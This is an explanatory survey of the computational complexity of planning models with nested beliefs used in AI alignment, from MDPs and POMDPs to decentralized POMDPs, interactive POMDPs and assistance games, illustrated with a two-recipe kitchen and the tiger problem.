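# Computational limits on recursive theory of mind in formal models of alignment

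## What do these models describe, and what does it mean to call them hard?

Theory of mind means attributing beliefs, goals and plans to another agent to predict or influence it. It becomes recursive when it extends to the other agent's beliefs about one's own beliefs, as in "I think that you think that I have not understood". Several formal models of AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want, contain this recursion because a machine reasons about a person who is reasoning about the machine. Computer scientists have shown that finding the best behaviour in most of these models takes a great deal of computation.

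The recursion arises in value learning, where a machine infers what a person wants from behaviour, feedback or interaction so that it can act on those wants. A person who knows that the machine is learning will act partly based on what they expect it to infer. To interpret the person's actions correctly, the machine therefore needs a model of the person's model of the machine.

### A kitchen with two recipes

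The running example here is a small cooking task from *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018). A person and a robot prepare a meal together. She wants either a sandwich (two units of bread, one of meat) or tomato soup (one of bread, one of meat, two of tomatoes). The robot does not know which, and she cannot tell it directly. At each step, each of them prepares one unit of one ingredient, or nothing, and sees what the other does. Both score 1 if they make the meal she wanted and 0 otherwise.

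Suppose she reaches first for bread. At depth 0, the robot has a belief about the recipe but none about anyone's beliefs. It treats her as a mechanism that reaches for bread more often when the recipe is a sandwich, so it raises the probability it assigns to the sandwich.

A depth-1 belief is a belief about a belief of that kind. If she wants soup, she may realize that starting with bread would push the robot towards the wrong recipe, and start instead with tomatoes, which only soup needs. At depth 2, the robot takes this reasoning into account. When she starts with bread, it concludes that she must want the sandwich, because she would have started with tomatoes if she had wanted soup. This is a much stronger conclusion than the robot could draw from the same action before. She might in turn count on the robot to draw it, which is depth 3, and nothing in the situation ends the series. The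 nesting depth, or level, of a model is the number of these steps it contains.

Inverse reinforcement learning, the most common method for inferring people's preferences from their actions, uses the lowest level of recursive reasoning. Malik and colleagues point out that it assumes the robot only watches and the person acts without considering the robot's need to learn.

### Five models, one change at a time

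If the robot can see the recipe and cooks alone, its problem is a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states (here, what is on the counter), a set of actions, a probability for each next state given the current state and action, and a reward. A policy assigns an action to every state at every time step, and the horizon is the number of steps.

In the next case, the robot can no longer see the recipe. The person is back, but she ignores the robot and chooses ingredients based only on her recipe and the state of the counter. That makes her part of the robot's environment, so the robot faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which one agent plans over time without seeing the full state. A POMDP is a tuple $\langle S, A, Z, T, O, r, \gamma \rangle$. $S$ is the set of states, which here include the recipe; $A$ is the set of actions; and $Z$ is the set of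 observations, here what the person does. $T(s,a,s')$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to $s'$, and $O(s',a,z)$ is the probability of observing $z$ when $a$ has led to $s'$. The reward function is $r$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much less a later reward counts than an earlier one.

Since the robot cannot see the state, it keeps a belief state $b$, a probability for each state, and revises it by Bayes' rule after taking action $a$ and observing $z$:

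$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,z)\,\sum_{s} T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\sum_{s''} O(s'',a,z)\,\sum_{s} T(s,a,s'')\,b(s)}$$

The sum in the numerator is the probability of each state after the action, given the old belief. Multiplying by $O$ gives more weight to states that make the observation more likely, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The recipe never changes, so the rule comes down to multiplying each recipe's prior probability by the probability of what she did. If she picks at random among the units her recipe still needs, her first pick is bread with probability 2/3 for a sandwich and 1/4 for soup. A robot that began at even odds and sees her pick bread then moves to (2/3) / (2/3 + 1/4) = 8/11, or about 73%, for the sandwich. If instead she always picks tomatoes first when she wants soup, the 1/4 becomes 0 and the same rule gives 100%. The arithmetic is the same at depth 0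 and depth 2, but $O$ differs, and to get $O$ right the robot has to know how she reasons about the robot. Once her choices respond to what the robot plans to do, $O$ is no longer a fixed table, and as Malik and colleagues note, the problem is no longer a POMDP.

If she also makes decisions, and a screen across the kitchen lets each of them see only part of what happens, the model becomes a decentralized POMDP (Dec-POMDP), in which several agents share one reward and each acts only on its own observations. *Formal Models and Algorithms for Decentralized Control of Multiple Agents* (Seuken and Zilberstein, 2005) describes a standard example with two agents in front of two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a treasure. Each agent can listen for an unreliable clue, which reduces the shared reward, but neither can tell the other what it heard. The penalty for opening the tiger's door is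 smaller if both open it together than if one does so alone, so it helps each agent to know what the other is about to do. A planner works out both policies together in advance, and the agents then carry them out separately. The definition of a Dec-POMDP doesn't include beliefs about beliefs, but they still matter because a good joint plan has to allow for what each agent will and will not have seen.

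An interactive POMDP (I-POMDP) represents those beliefs explicitly. It models the problem from the point of view of one agent, say the robot, and adds to the hidden state a model of the person that includes what she wants, what she believes and how she decides. Her beliefs may be about the robot, in which case the robot's model of her contains a model of the robot, and so on down to some level. The agents can have different rewards.

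In an assistance game, also called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the kitchen again has no screen, so the person and robot both see the counter and each other's actions. They also share a reward function. The only thing hidden from the robot is the reward parameter θ, which determines what the person wants; in the kitchen, it is the recipe. An assistance game is thus a Dec-POMDP with one fully informed player, the person. Unlike in the POMDP version, she plans around the robot's belief, which her actions change.

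### Decision problems, reductions and completeness

Complexity theory mostly deals with decision problems, which have a yes-or-no answer. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2000) puts planning into this form: given a model, a horizon and a number K, is there a policy with an expected total reward of at least K? In the kitchen, the question might be whether the pair can produce the right meal within four steps with probability at least 0.9. Computing the best attainable reward would answer every such question, so optimal planning is at least as hard as the yes-or-no version.

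Theorists compare the difficulty of two problems using reductions. A reduction from problem A to problem B is a fast procedure that turns any instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer. If one exists, a fast method for B yields a fast method for A, so B is at least as hard as A. To show that planning is hard, then, one translates a known hard problem into planning, not the other way around. A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, and complete if it also belongs to the class.

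The relevant complexity classes differ in how much time or memory they allow as the input grows. "Polynomial" means bounded by a fixed power of the input's length $n$, such as $n^3$. "Exponential" means that $n$ appears in the exponent, as in $2^n$.

| Class | What belongs to it | Picture |
|---|---|---|
| P | Problems solvable in polynomial time | Finding the shortest route between two towns on a map |
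| NP | Problems where a "yes" has a solution that one can check in polynomial time | Filling in a very large Sudoku grid |
| PSPACE | Problems solvable with polynomial memory, however long it takes | Playing out every line of a short board game, wiping the board after each |
| EXP | Problems solvable in exponential time | Deciding who wins at chess on an $n \times n$ board |
| NEXP | Problems where a "yes" has a solution, possibly exponentially long, that one can check in exponential time | Tiling a floor a billion tiles wide from a short list of tile types and matching rules |
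| Undecidable | Problems that no algorithm answers correctly on every input | Telling whether an arbitrary program will ever stop |

Each class from NP to NEXP contains the one before it. Bernstein and colleagues place the first three planning models on this scale. With a finite horizon, MDPs are P-complete, POMDPs are PSPACE-complete, and Dec-POMDPs with two or more agents are NEXP-complete. For the last result, they translate the tiling puzzle into a planning problem for two agents who cannot share their observations.

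### Which differences are proved

It is proven that P differs from both EXP and NEXP, because a large enough increase in the time allowed always makes more problems solvable. It is widely believed, but unproved, that P differs from NP and from PSPACE, and that EXP differs from NEXP. In the sequence P, NP, PSPACE, EXP, each class contains the one before it. Since P and EXP differ, at least one class in the sequence must be strictly larger than the one before it, but nobody has proved which.

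The planning results differ in certainty in the same way. No polynomial-time algorithm for Dec-POMDPs can exist, because P and NEXP are known to be different. For POMDPs, Bernstein and colleagues say only that there is "probably" none. They also expect Dec-POMDPs to need doubly exponential time in the worst case, where the exponent itself grows exponentially, but the separation of P from NEXP does not prove this.

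AI systems have recently proved a good deal in this area without settling these questions. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP differs from VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P and NP. The theorist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's blog post *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the proof supplies no technique for separating the traditional classes. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives 96% as his confidence that P differs from NP. The two disagree widely about when a proof of that will come. Fortnow does not expect to see one in his lifetime (Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, 2026), whereas Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, quote Aaronson as feeling that it "is not far". A proof that P differs from NP would matter for planning because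 PSPACE contains NP, so P would also differ from PSPACE and the claim about POMDPs would no longer need its "probably". It would not settle whether EXP differs from NEXP.

In October 2026, OpenAI refuted a widely used assumption called the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) followed with a second refutation. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values for $n$ variables that satisfy a list of conditions on three variables each. It held that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps for some constant $c > 0$. Hardness results that assumed the hypothesis have lost their support, but the completeness results for planning never relied on it.

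The new algorithm slightly lowers the best known running time for problems in NEXP. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), any computation that guesses a solution and checks it in $t$ steps can be done without guessing in time $2^{O(t(\log\log t)^3/\sqrt{\log t})}$. Trying every guess takes $2^{O(t)}$. For a problem with $t = 2^n$, the exponent falls from about $2^n$ to about $2^n(\log n)^3/\sqrt{n}$, so the running time is still doubly exponential.

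### Worst cases, horizons and encodings

All of these results describe how the computing resources needed for the hardest inputs grow as the inputs' descriptions get longer. They don't establish how hard any single kitchen is, and a laptop can solve the one with two recipes. In that kitchen, the robot has four options at each step and then sees one of four actions by the person, so it has 4 possible plans for one step, 1,024 for two, about 4.4 trillion for three, and a 52-digit number for four. But the number of plans is a poor guide to difficulty, because a good algorithm doesn't list them one by one. POMDPs have doubly exponentially many plans, yet solving them never takes more than exponential time, since PSPACE lies inside EXP.

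Growth rates can make a problem look easier or harder than it is in practice. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's faster algorithm for 3-SAT amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, which covers anything that could fit in a computer. Fortnow remarks in Computational Complexity's *Does Programming Help You Understand Complexity?* (2026) that programs for satisfiability problems such as 3-SAT are now so good that people have to search for instances the programs cannot solve. Other hard problems may not be as manageable. Seuken and Zilberstein judged in 2005 that optimal algorithms for Dec-POMDPs had little practical use, and they attributed this to the complexity results.

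The exact wording of the problem matters too. Bernstein and colleagues assume a horizon shorter than the number of states, and warn that their upper bounds may fail without that limit. This is partly because a horizon of a million steps can be written in twenty binary digits, so a short problem description can require a very long plan. With no horizon at all, some planning questions become undecidable. The threshold K is also exact, so finding a plan whose reward is close to the best is a different problem, which may or may not be easier.

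Whether a problem counts as hard also depends on how its input is encoded. The results above assume a full table of transition probabilities and rewards, with an entry for every combination of state and action. A kitchen described by thirty yes-or-no facts has more than a billion states. The same algorithm, performing the same steps, can therefore run in time polynomial in the size of the table but exponential in the number of facts. The choice of encoding needs even more care when models contain other models. The description of the robot may have to include its model of the person, and within that her model of the robot, so each extra level can lengthen the input against which running time is measured.

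## How hard is planning when no one sees the whole state?

Planning gets harder when a single agent can't see the whole state, which turns an MDP into a POMDP. It gets harder again when two agents have to act together and neither knows what the other has seen. This second change takes the problem from PSPACE to NEXP, and most of this section is about why.

### One agent with a partial view

In an MDP, a planner can work backwards. It finds the best action and its value for every state at the last step, uses those values to do the same for the step before, and continues to the start. If there are at most $m$ states, $m$ actions and $m$ steps, this takes on the order of $m^4$ operations, according to *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026). Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* that the problem is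 P-complete, so running many processors in parallel probably can't speed it up dramatically.

Working backwards relies on the current state being all that matters. In a POMDP the agent doesn't see the state, and its latest observation is not an adequate substitute. In the single-agent tiger problem, suppose each clue points to the tiger's door 85% of the time, and the agent has just heard a growl on the left. If this is its first clue, the tiger is on the left with probability 85%. The probability is 97% if one earlier clue also pointed left, and 50% if that clue pointed right. The latest observation is the same in all three cases, but the sensible action may differ. A policy therefore has to depend on the history.

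A belief state keeps all the useful information in the history, so one can treat a POMDP as an MDP whose states are beliefs. This avoids planning over every possible history, the number of which grows exponentially with the horizon (the curse of history). But a grid of beliefs fine enough to plan with grows exponentially with the number of hidden states (the curse of dimensionality).

Exponentially many histories still don't require exponential memory. Let $\alpha(s)$ be the probability that the agent has seen what it has seen and that the state is now $s$, given its actions so far. With $h$ steps left, the best attainable reward, weighted by the probability of getting this far, is

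$$V_h(\alpha) = \max_a \Big[ \sum_s \alpha(s)\, r(s,a) + \sum_z V_{h-1}(\alpha_{a,z}) \Big], \qquad \alpha_{a,z}(s') = O(s',a,z) \sum_s T(s,a,s')\,\alpha(s)$$

with $V_0 = 0$. The expression for $\alpha_{a,z}$ is the numerator of Bayes' rule. A computer can evaluate the formula by following one sequence of actions and observations to the end, backing up a step, trying the next branch, and erasing each branch once it has the value. At any moment it stores one list of weights, one running total and one best value so far for each step of the current path. The path is only as long as the horizon, so the memory stays polynomial even though the time doesn't.

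Planning in a POMDP is hard because a POMDP can encode a game in which the agent's choices alternate with chance moves, and the agent needs a good reply to each chance move.

The maximum in the formula is inside the sum over observations, so the planner can choose the best action after one history without considering what it will do after another. In the four-step kitchen, the search follows $4^7 = 16{,}384$ sequences of actions and observations, though the number of complete plans has 52 digits.

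All of this assumes a finite horizon. *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022) points out that with an infinite horizon and discounted rewards, no algorithm can decide in every case whether some policy reaches a given value.

### Settling for nearly the best

Accepting an almost optimal policy doesn't help in general. Golowich and colleagues report that when rewards lie between 0 and 1, even computing the best value to within a fixed constant is PSPACE-hard. They also prove, under a standard assumption about complexity classes, that some POMDPs have no compactly describable policy that comes close to the best. Policies that react only to the latest observation have compact descriptions, but such a policy can be arbitrarily bad, and finding the best one is NP-hard.

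The hard cases have something odd in common, though. Golowich and colleagues looked at an early reduction that proves NP-hardness and noticed that its agent gets no information about the hidden state at all. They asked what happens if observations are always somewhat informative. Their condition, called $\gamma$-observability, is that for any two beliefs $b$ and $b'$ the resulting distributions of observations differ by at least $\gamma$ times as much as the beliefs do:

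$$\| O^\top b - O^\top b' \|_1 \ge \gamma\, \| b - b' \|_1$$

Here $O$ is the table of observation probabilities. A sensor that reports the true state half the time and a random state otherwise satisfies this with $\gamma = 1/2$.

Under this condition, old information stops mattering. If an agent starts with a uniform belief instead of the correct one, the expected gap between the two beliefs after $t$ steps is at most $(1-\gamma^4)^t |S|$. With 100 states and $\gamma = 1/2$, the bound falls below 0.01 after 143 steps. A planner can therefore ignore all but the recent history. Golowich and colleagues use this to build an algorithm that finds a near-optimal policy in quasipolynomial time, such as $n^{\log n}$, which grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than $2^n$.

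Dobson and colleagues weakened the condition in November 2026. They require only a decoder, a rule that guesses the state from a single observation and is right with probability at least $\rho$ in every state. In the kitchen, an observer who sees only the person's first pick could guess "sandwich" for bread and "soup" for tomatoes, and for meat could guess "sandwich" one time in seven and "soup" otherwise. If the person picks at random among the units she needs, this guess is right with probability 5/7 for either recipe. The planner never learns which guesses were right. But if each is right at least half the time, at least one of the last ten almost certainly was, and the planner can keep a probability distribution over when the last correct guess occurred instead of the full history. This again gives near-optimal policies in quasipolynomial time for any fixed $\rho$. The condition is also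 easy to check, because a computer can find the best decoder in polynomial time, whereas computing the best $\gamma$ is NP-hard.

Golowich and colleagues also proved that no polynomial-time method exists for observable POMDPs if the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds, and Dobson and colleagues extended this result to decodable POMDPs. The hypothesis is unproven, so these proofs leave open whether a polynomial-time method exists.

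In practice, computing time tends to depend more on the length of the task, called the horizon, than on the number of states. *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (2026) covers problems where the agent doesn't know which of several models describes its surroundings. On a benchmark in which a rover decides which rocks to sample, and in two robot tasks, computing time rose only slightly with the number of states, and the horizon was the main obstacle. On the instances that finished, the paper's solver was on average 14,537 times faster than an earlier one.

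### Two agents who cannot compare notes

A Dec-POMDP for two agents is a tuple $\langle S, A_1, A_2, Z_1, Z_2, T, O, r, H \rangle$. Each agent $i$ has its own actions $A_i$ and observations $Z_i$. The next state depends on both actions through $T(s, a_1, a_2, s')$, and $O$ gives the probability of each pair of observations. The agents share a single reward $r$, and $H$ is the horizon. A local policy assigns an action to every sequence of observations that one agent might receive, and a joint policy is a pair of local policies.

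A local policy is easiest to picture as a tree. The root is the first action, each branch is an observation, and each branch leads to the next action. In the two-agent tiger problem an agent has three actions (open left, open right, listen) and two observations. Over three steps the tree has $1 + 2 + 4 = 7$ places to fill in, so there are $3^7 = 2{,}187$ local policies. Over four steps there are 15 places and $3^{15} = 14{,}348{,}907$ policies. For two agents one squares these numbers, which gives about 4.8 million joint policies at horizon 3 and 206 trillion at horizon 4. In general one agent has

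$$|A_i|^{(|Z_i|^H - 1)/(|Z_i| - 1)}$$

policies, which is doubly exponential in the horizon. According to *An Investigation into Mathematical Programming for Finite Horizon Decentralized POMDPs* (2014), the best joint policies are worth 5.19 at horizon 3 and 4.80 at horizon 4. An extra step makes the game worth less here, because the agents can't decline to play it.

POMDPs also have doubly exponentially many policies, so the count alone doesn't show that planning is harder here. The difference is that the planner can no longer choose the best action for each history separately. Suppose agent 1 has heard two growls on the left and is about to act for the last time. Opening the right-hand door is less dangerous if agent 2 opens it too, but agent 2 may have heard left-left, left-right, right-left or right-right. The value of opening the door therefore depends on what agent 2's policy prescribes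 in all four cases. The best action for agent 2 in each case depends in turn on what agent 1 would do after each of its own four histories, so the planner has to choose all eight actions together.

One can state the same constraint using a single tree for the whole team, with a branch for every pair of observations. If agent 1 can't distinguish two points in that tree, it must do the same thing at both. Brafman, Shani and Zilberstein (2013) use this form in *Qualitative Planning under Partial Observability in Multi-Agent Domains* and note that many trees that look like good team plans violate the constraint, so no team could carry them out.

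For the same reason, the agents have no shared belief state that could replace the history. Agent 1 can use a probability for each state of the world to judge where the tiger might be, but not to predict what agent 2 will do. Two histories can give agent 1 the same beliefs about the world but give agent 2 different information. Agent 1 would therefore also need beliefs about agent 2's information, and agent 2's actions depend on beliefs that depend on agent 1's actions. Brafman and colleagues describe planning on local beliefs as circular unless the joint policy is fixed first. Interactive POMDPs model these beliefs explicitly, which creates difficulties of its own.

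If one agent's policy is fixed, the circularity disappears. The other agent faces an ordinary POMDP in which its partner is a part of the environment that has memory. Some of the solvers below exploit this.

### The proof by tiling

In 2000, Bernstein and colleagues published a proof that Dec-POMDPs are NEXP-complete, followed by a stronger version in 2002. The half showing that the problem is in NEXP is short. If the answer is "yes", there is a joint policy that shows it and can be checked in exponential time. The horizon is smaller than the number of states, so each agent has at most exponentially many histories, and both agents' policy trees can be written down in exponential time. Checking them means going through every pair of observation sequences, working out the probability of each state, and adding up the expected reward.

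The other half translates tiling into planning. A tiling problem gives the width $n$ of a square floor, a list of tile types, and rules for which types may lie side by side or one above the other. A particular type must go in the corner. The task is to decide whether a legal tiling of the floor exists.

The reduction from the tiling problem can't use one state of the environment for each pair of squares. The problem specifies $n$ in binary, so a floor $2^{30}$ tiles wide takes only 31 digits to describe but has about $10^{18}$ squares, and a reduction that runs in polynomial time can't produce tables of that size. Bernstein and colleagues instead use a five-phase process that questions the two agents separately, so that neither hears what the other is asked or answers.

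1. **Select.** The process picks one bit position in each agent's future square address and the value that bit will have. It stores only these.
2. **Generate.** It draws the rest of the two addresses at random, shows each agent its own address bit by bit, and forgets the bits as it goes.
3. **Query.** Each agent names a tile type for its square, and the process stores both answers.
4. **Echo.** Each agent repeats its address bit by bit. The process compares the two streams and keeps track of whether the squares are identical, side by side, one above the other, or apart. An agent that gets its stored bit wrong incurs a reward of −1.
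5. **Test.** If the squares are identical, the tile types must match. If they are neighbours, the types must obey the rules, and if both are the corner square, both must have the required type. Any violation costs −1.

Correct behaviour earns 0 throughout and the threshold $K$ is also 0, so a joint policy passes only if it has no chance of incurring a penalty.

If a legal tiling exists, the agents can pass by agreeing on it in advance, answering from it, and echoing honestly. It is harder to show that they can't pass any other way. An agent doesn't know which of its bits the process has stored, so any false echo risks a penalty. Since the echoes are honest, the process can determine correctly how the two squares are related. It may give both agents the same square, so both must answer from the same tiling, and it may give them any two neighbouring squares, so that tiling must be legal everywhere.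 The questioning takes $4 \log_2 n + 4$ steps, or 124 for the floor with $10^{18}$ squares. Each agent names only one tile per run, but its policy must contain an answer for every square.

The proof of 2000 had no echo phase. Its process worked out how the squares were related while drawing them and hid the result from both agents, which left open whether the problem is still this hard when nothing is hidden from both at once. The later version adds the echo phase, so the two agents' observations together always determine the state exactly. This case, called a decentralized MDP, is still NEXP-complete. So the difficulty doesn't come from missing information, since the two agents hold all of it between them. It doesn't come from chance either. Brafman and colleagues removed the probabilities, asked only whether the agents can guarantee reaching a goal, and found the same complexity.

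The reduction also proves that planning in Dec-POMDPs is hard without relying on any unproved assumption. A polynomial-time planner for Dec-POMDPs could be used to solve tiling, and therefore every problem in NEXP, in polynomial time. This is impossible because NEXP is known to contain problems that cannot be solved in polynomial time.

### A coordinator who knows only what everyone knows

Nevertheless, Nayyar and colleagues (2013) described a general way to turn a team problem back into a problem for one agent. They imagine a coordinator who sees only the common information, meaning what all the agents have observed. At each step, the coordinator gives each agent a prescription rather than an action, because the action should depend on things only that agent has seen. A prescription is a rule that assigns an action to every piece of private information the agent might have. The agent then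 takes the action the rule assigns to the information it actually has.

No agent has to act as the coordinator. The prescriptions depend only on common information, so each agent can compute them itself, and the team loses nothing compared with the best joint policy. The coordinator's problem is a POMDP whose hidden state is the state of the world plus every agent's private information, and whose actions are sets of prescriptions.

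The reduction moves the difficulty into the size of the POMDP, because the number of prescriptions grows so quickly. In the tiger problem the agents share no clues, so at step 3 each has four possible private histories, and there are $3^4 = 81$ prescriptions for each agent, or 6,561 pairs. At step 10 each agent has 512 possible histories, and the number of prescriptions for one agent has 245 digits.

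The reduction is useful when there is little private information. For instance, if the agents pool everything they have seen every $d$ steps, their private histories never cover more than $d$ steps. Even then, the computation required grows quickly with $d$. Bernstein and colleagues mention a 1996 planning algorithm for such teams whose state space grows doubly exponentially with the delay. When only one agent has private information, as in an assistance game, the reduction takes a simpler form.

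### What makes the problem easier

This kind of planning is hard because knowledge is divided among the agents. It gets easier when they communicate or need to know less about each other, but only within narrow limits.

| Team problem | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Free sharing of all observations, which together reveal the state | P-complete |
| Free sharing of all observations, state still uncertain | PSPACE-complete |
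| Messages that cost something | NEXP-complete |
| Independent transitions and observations, state jointly observable | NP-complete |
| The same, with a single goal and equal action costs | P-complete |
| Independent rewards only | NEXP-complete |
| Separate rewards, but some events on one side affect the other | NEXP-complete |
| Separate rewards, but each agent's choices affect which actions the other has | NEXP-complete |

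Agents who can share all their observations without penalty are in effect a single agent. Goldman and Zilberstein (2004), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, observe that the problem is then P-complete if the shared observations reveal the state, and a POMDP if they don't. When messages carry a penalty, the worst-case complexity is the same as without communication. Seuken and Zilberstein show this by treating each message as one more action for the sender and one more observation for the receiver, which makes a Dec-POMDP with communication a slightly larger Dec-POMDP. The agents may well do better by communicating, but the planner must also decide when a message is worth the penalty.

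The other route is independence. Suppose two rovers have to meet on a grid. Each knows its own position but can't see the other, and neither can affect how the other moves or what it observes. Goldman and Zilberstein prove that each rover then needs only its current position and the time to choose its moves, because its earlier positions tell it nothing about its partner. On a ten-by-ten grid over 20 steps, a local policy has 2,000 entries, while a full history tree has more than a million even with only two possible observations. One can guess and check such short policies in polynomial time, which puts the problem in NP. If there is a single meeting point and every move carries the same penalty, each rover should take its own best route there, and the problem is in P. Having a goal doesn't make the problem easier without independence, and their paper leaves open whether independence helps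 when part of the state is hidden even from the rovers' combined observations.

Allen and Zilberstein (2009), in *Complexity of Decentralized Control*, found that these conditions can hardly be loosened before the problem becomes NEXP-complete again. They first reversed the rovers' situation, giving each agent its own separate reward but letting the agents affect each other's movements and observations. This problem is NEXP-complete. So are problems in which the agents are almost entirely separate. In one example, two people share only a rowboat, which is no longer on this side of the stream once one of them has crossed in it. The proofs follow the tiling construction, using the agents' few interactions in place of shared rewards.

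These are worst cases. The same paper shows that the problem's complexity drops to NP if one agent affects the other only through specified events and the number of such dependencies grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of states. Allen and Zilberstein also stress that many particular problems with a rowboat are easy.

Allen and Zilberstein cite a proof by Goldsmith and Mundhenk that the complexity of planning can rise to $\text{NEXP}^{\text{NP}}$ when teams compete. This class contains the problems that a NEXP procedure could solve if it also got instant answers to questions in NP. Roughly, after guessing a policy for one team, the procedure must still check whether the other team has a reply that defeats it. An assistance game avoids this extra difficulty by assuming that the person and the machine have the same reward.

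### What solvers can do

Rabinovich and colleagues proved in 2003 that finding a joint policy close to the optimum for a decentralized MDP is still NEXP-hard, as Goldman and Zilberstein report. Any practical method therefore has to give up more than exact optimality, usually the guarantee that its answer is close to the best.

With that concession, planning horizons can be very long. Seuken and Zilberstein's *Improved Memory-Bounded Dynamic Programming for Decentralized POMDPs* describes a method that builds policy trees from the last step backwards. At each stage it keeps only a fixed number of trees, chosen because they do well in situations the team is likely to reach. By 2007 this method had handled the tiger problem over 100,000 steps, but it scaled poorly with the number of observations. With two actions and five observations per agent, keeping just five trees meant comparing 39,062,500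 pairs at every stage. The improved version therefore builds its trees around the few most likely observations and fills in the rest with a quick search.

Recent solvers make similar trade-offs, for example by giving each agent a few memory states instead of its whole history to keep policies short. *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (2026) reports results for the tiger problem over 50 steps. With one memory state per agent, which leaves no room for earlier clues, the team's total reward was −80.90. It rose to 54.11 with two states and 71.64 with three, then fell to 69.71 with four. An extra memory state can't make the best policy worse, so the search must have missed the best four-state policy.

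In the same work, two much larger benchmarks, in which robots push boxes or explore Mars, turned out to be easier than the tiger problem. Agents in these benchmarks can do well by reacting to what they currently see. The number of states is evidently a poor measure of difficulty for teams, as it was for single agents, and what the agents need to remember is a better one.

Planners must track histories even when the effects of actions are fully predictable. *Scalable Solution Methods for Dec-POMDPs with Deterministic Dynamics* (2025) explains that leading planners use a probability distribution over all the agents' joint histories, and that the number of joint histories grows exponentially as long as the starting state is uncertain. Its alternative method improves one agent's policy while holding the others fixed, which is the single-agent problem described above, and then moves on to the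 next agent. This ends in a Nash equilibrium, a joint policy that no agent can improve alone. There may be a much better joint policy that the team could reach only by changing several agents' policies at once.

A team that has found a decent policy by such means may still want to know how close it is to the best one. Koops, Junges and Jansen (2024), in *Approximate Dec-POMDP Solving Using Multi-Agent A\**, compute an upper bound on the value of any joint policy by solving an easier problem in which the agents periodically learn the true state. The gap between this bound and the value of the team's policy limits how much better any other policy could be.

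## What does it cost to model another agent's beliefs?

A team in a Dec-POMDP has no compact belief state. An interactive POMDP (I-POMDP) restores one by including a model of the other agent in the hidden state. To use such a model, an agent has to solve the other agent's planning problem as well as its own. If that problem contains a model of the first agent, the first agent must also solve a third problem inside the second, and so on.

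### A hidden state that includes the other agent

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2005), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, defined the I-POMDP for an agent $i$ that shares its environment with an agent $j$. It is a tuple $\langle IS_i, A, Z_i, T_i, O_i, R_i \rangle$ with

$$IS_i = S \times M_j$$

Each element of $IS_i$ is an interactive state, which pairs a physical state with a possible model of $j$. $A$ is the set of joint actions. The other parts work as in a POMDP, except that state transitions, $i$'s observations and $i$'s rewards can all depend on both agents' actions.

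A model of $j$ is any computable rule that turns what $j$ has observed into probabilities for $j$'s next action. Subintentional models do this without attributing beliefs or goals to $j$. The simplest gives every action the same probability, and a more powerful one is a small machine with a few memory states. An intentional model consists of a belief and a "frame", which lists $j$'s actions, observations, rewards and horizon and how $j$ thinks the world works. Under an intentional model, $j$ picks the best action given its belief and frame, so $i$ must solve a planning problem to predict what $j$ will do.

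Under the framework's assumptions, agent $i$ cannot directly observe agent $j$'s model or directly change it through its actions. In the kitchen, the robot can learn the recipe only by watching what the person does, and it can influence her beliefs only by acting where she will see it, for example by reaching for tomatoes.

Agent $i$ looks for its best response to what it expects $j$ to do, rather than following a joint plan worked out in advance, as in a Dec-POMDP.

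### Building the levels from the bottom

Agent $j$'s belief may be about $i$, whose belief may be about $j$, and the definition so far puts no end to this. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi note that without a limit, even a single belief update is computable only as the limit of better and better approximations. They therefore define a finitely nested version, starting from level 0:

$$IS_{i,0} = S, \qquad IS_{i,l} = S \times M_{j,l-1}$$

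A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the physical state and treats the other agent's actions as noise, so its problem is an ordinary POMDP. A level-1 agent has beliefs about the physical state and about level-0 models of the other agent. A level-2 agent has beliefs about models up to level 1, and so on. Subintentional models are available at every level.

Nested beliefs quickly become complicated. In the tiger game, a level-0 belief is one number, the probability that the tiger is on the left. A level-1 belief has to cover every probability $j$ might hold, so it consists of two curves from 0 to 1, one for each position of the tiger. A level-2 belief is a probability distribution over such pairs of curves. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2009), in *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs*, point out that the curves can have any shape, so no fixed number of parameters can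 describe them all. Practical methods have to restrict the shapes or approximate them.

### One belief update in the tiger game

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi use a version of the tiger game in which each agent receives its own reward of 10 for opening the door to the treasure, −100 for opening the tiger's door, and −1 for listening. Whenever either agent opens a door, the tiger moves to a random side. An agent that listens hears a growl from the tiger's side 85% of the time. It also hears a creak if the other agent opened a door, or silence if it didn't, with 90% accuracy.

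Suppose $i$ has no idea where the tiger is and knows that $j$ has no idea either. Agent $i$ listens and hears a growl on the left but no creak. The update then has five steps.

1. **Predict $j$'s action.** Agent $i$ solves $j$'s POMDP for a belief of 50% and finds that $j$ will listen.
2. **Predict the physical state.** Both agents listened, so the tiger hasn't moved.
3. **Consider what $j$ may have heard.** If the tiger is on the left, $j$ heard it on the left with probability 85% and on the right with probability 15%. If it is on the right, these figures swap.
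4. **Update $j$'s belief for each possibility.** A growl on the left takes $j$ from 50% to 85% for the left-hand side, and a growl on the right takes it to 15%.
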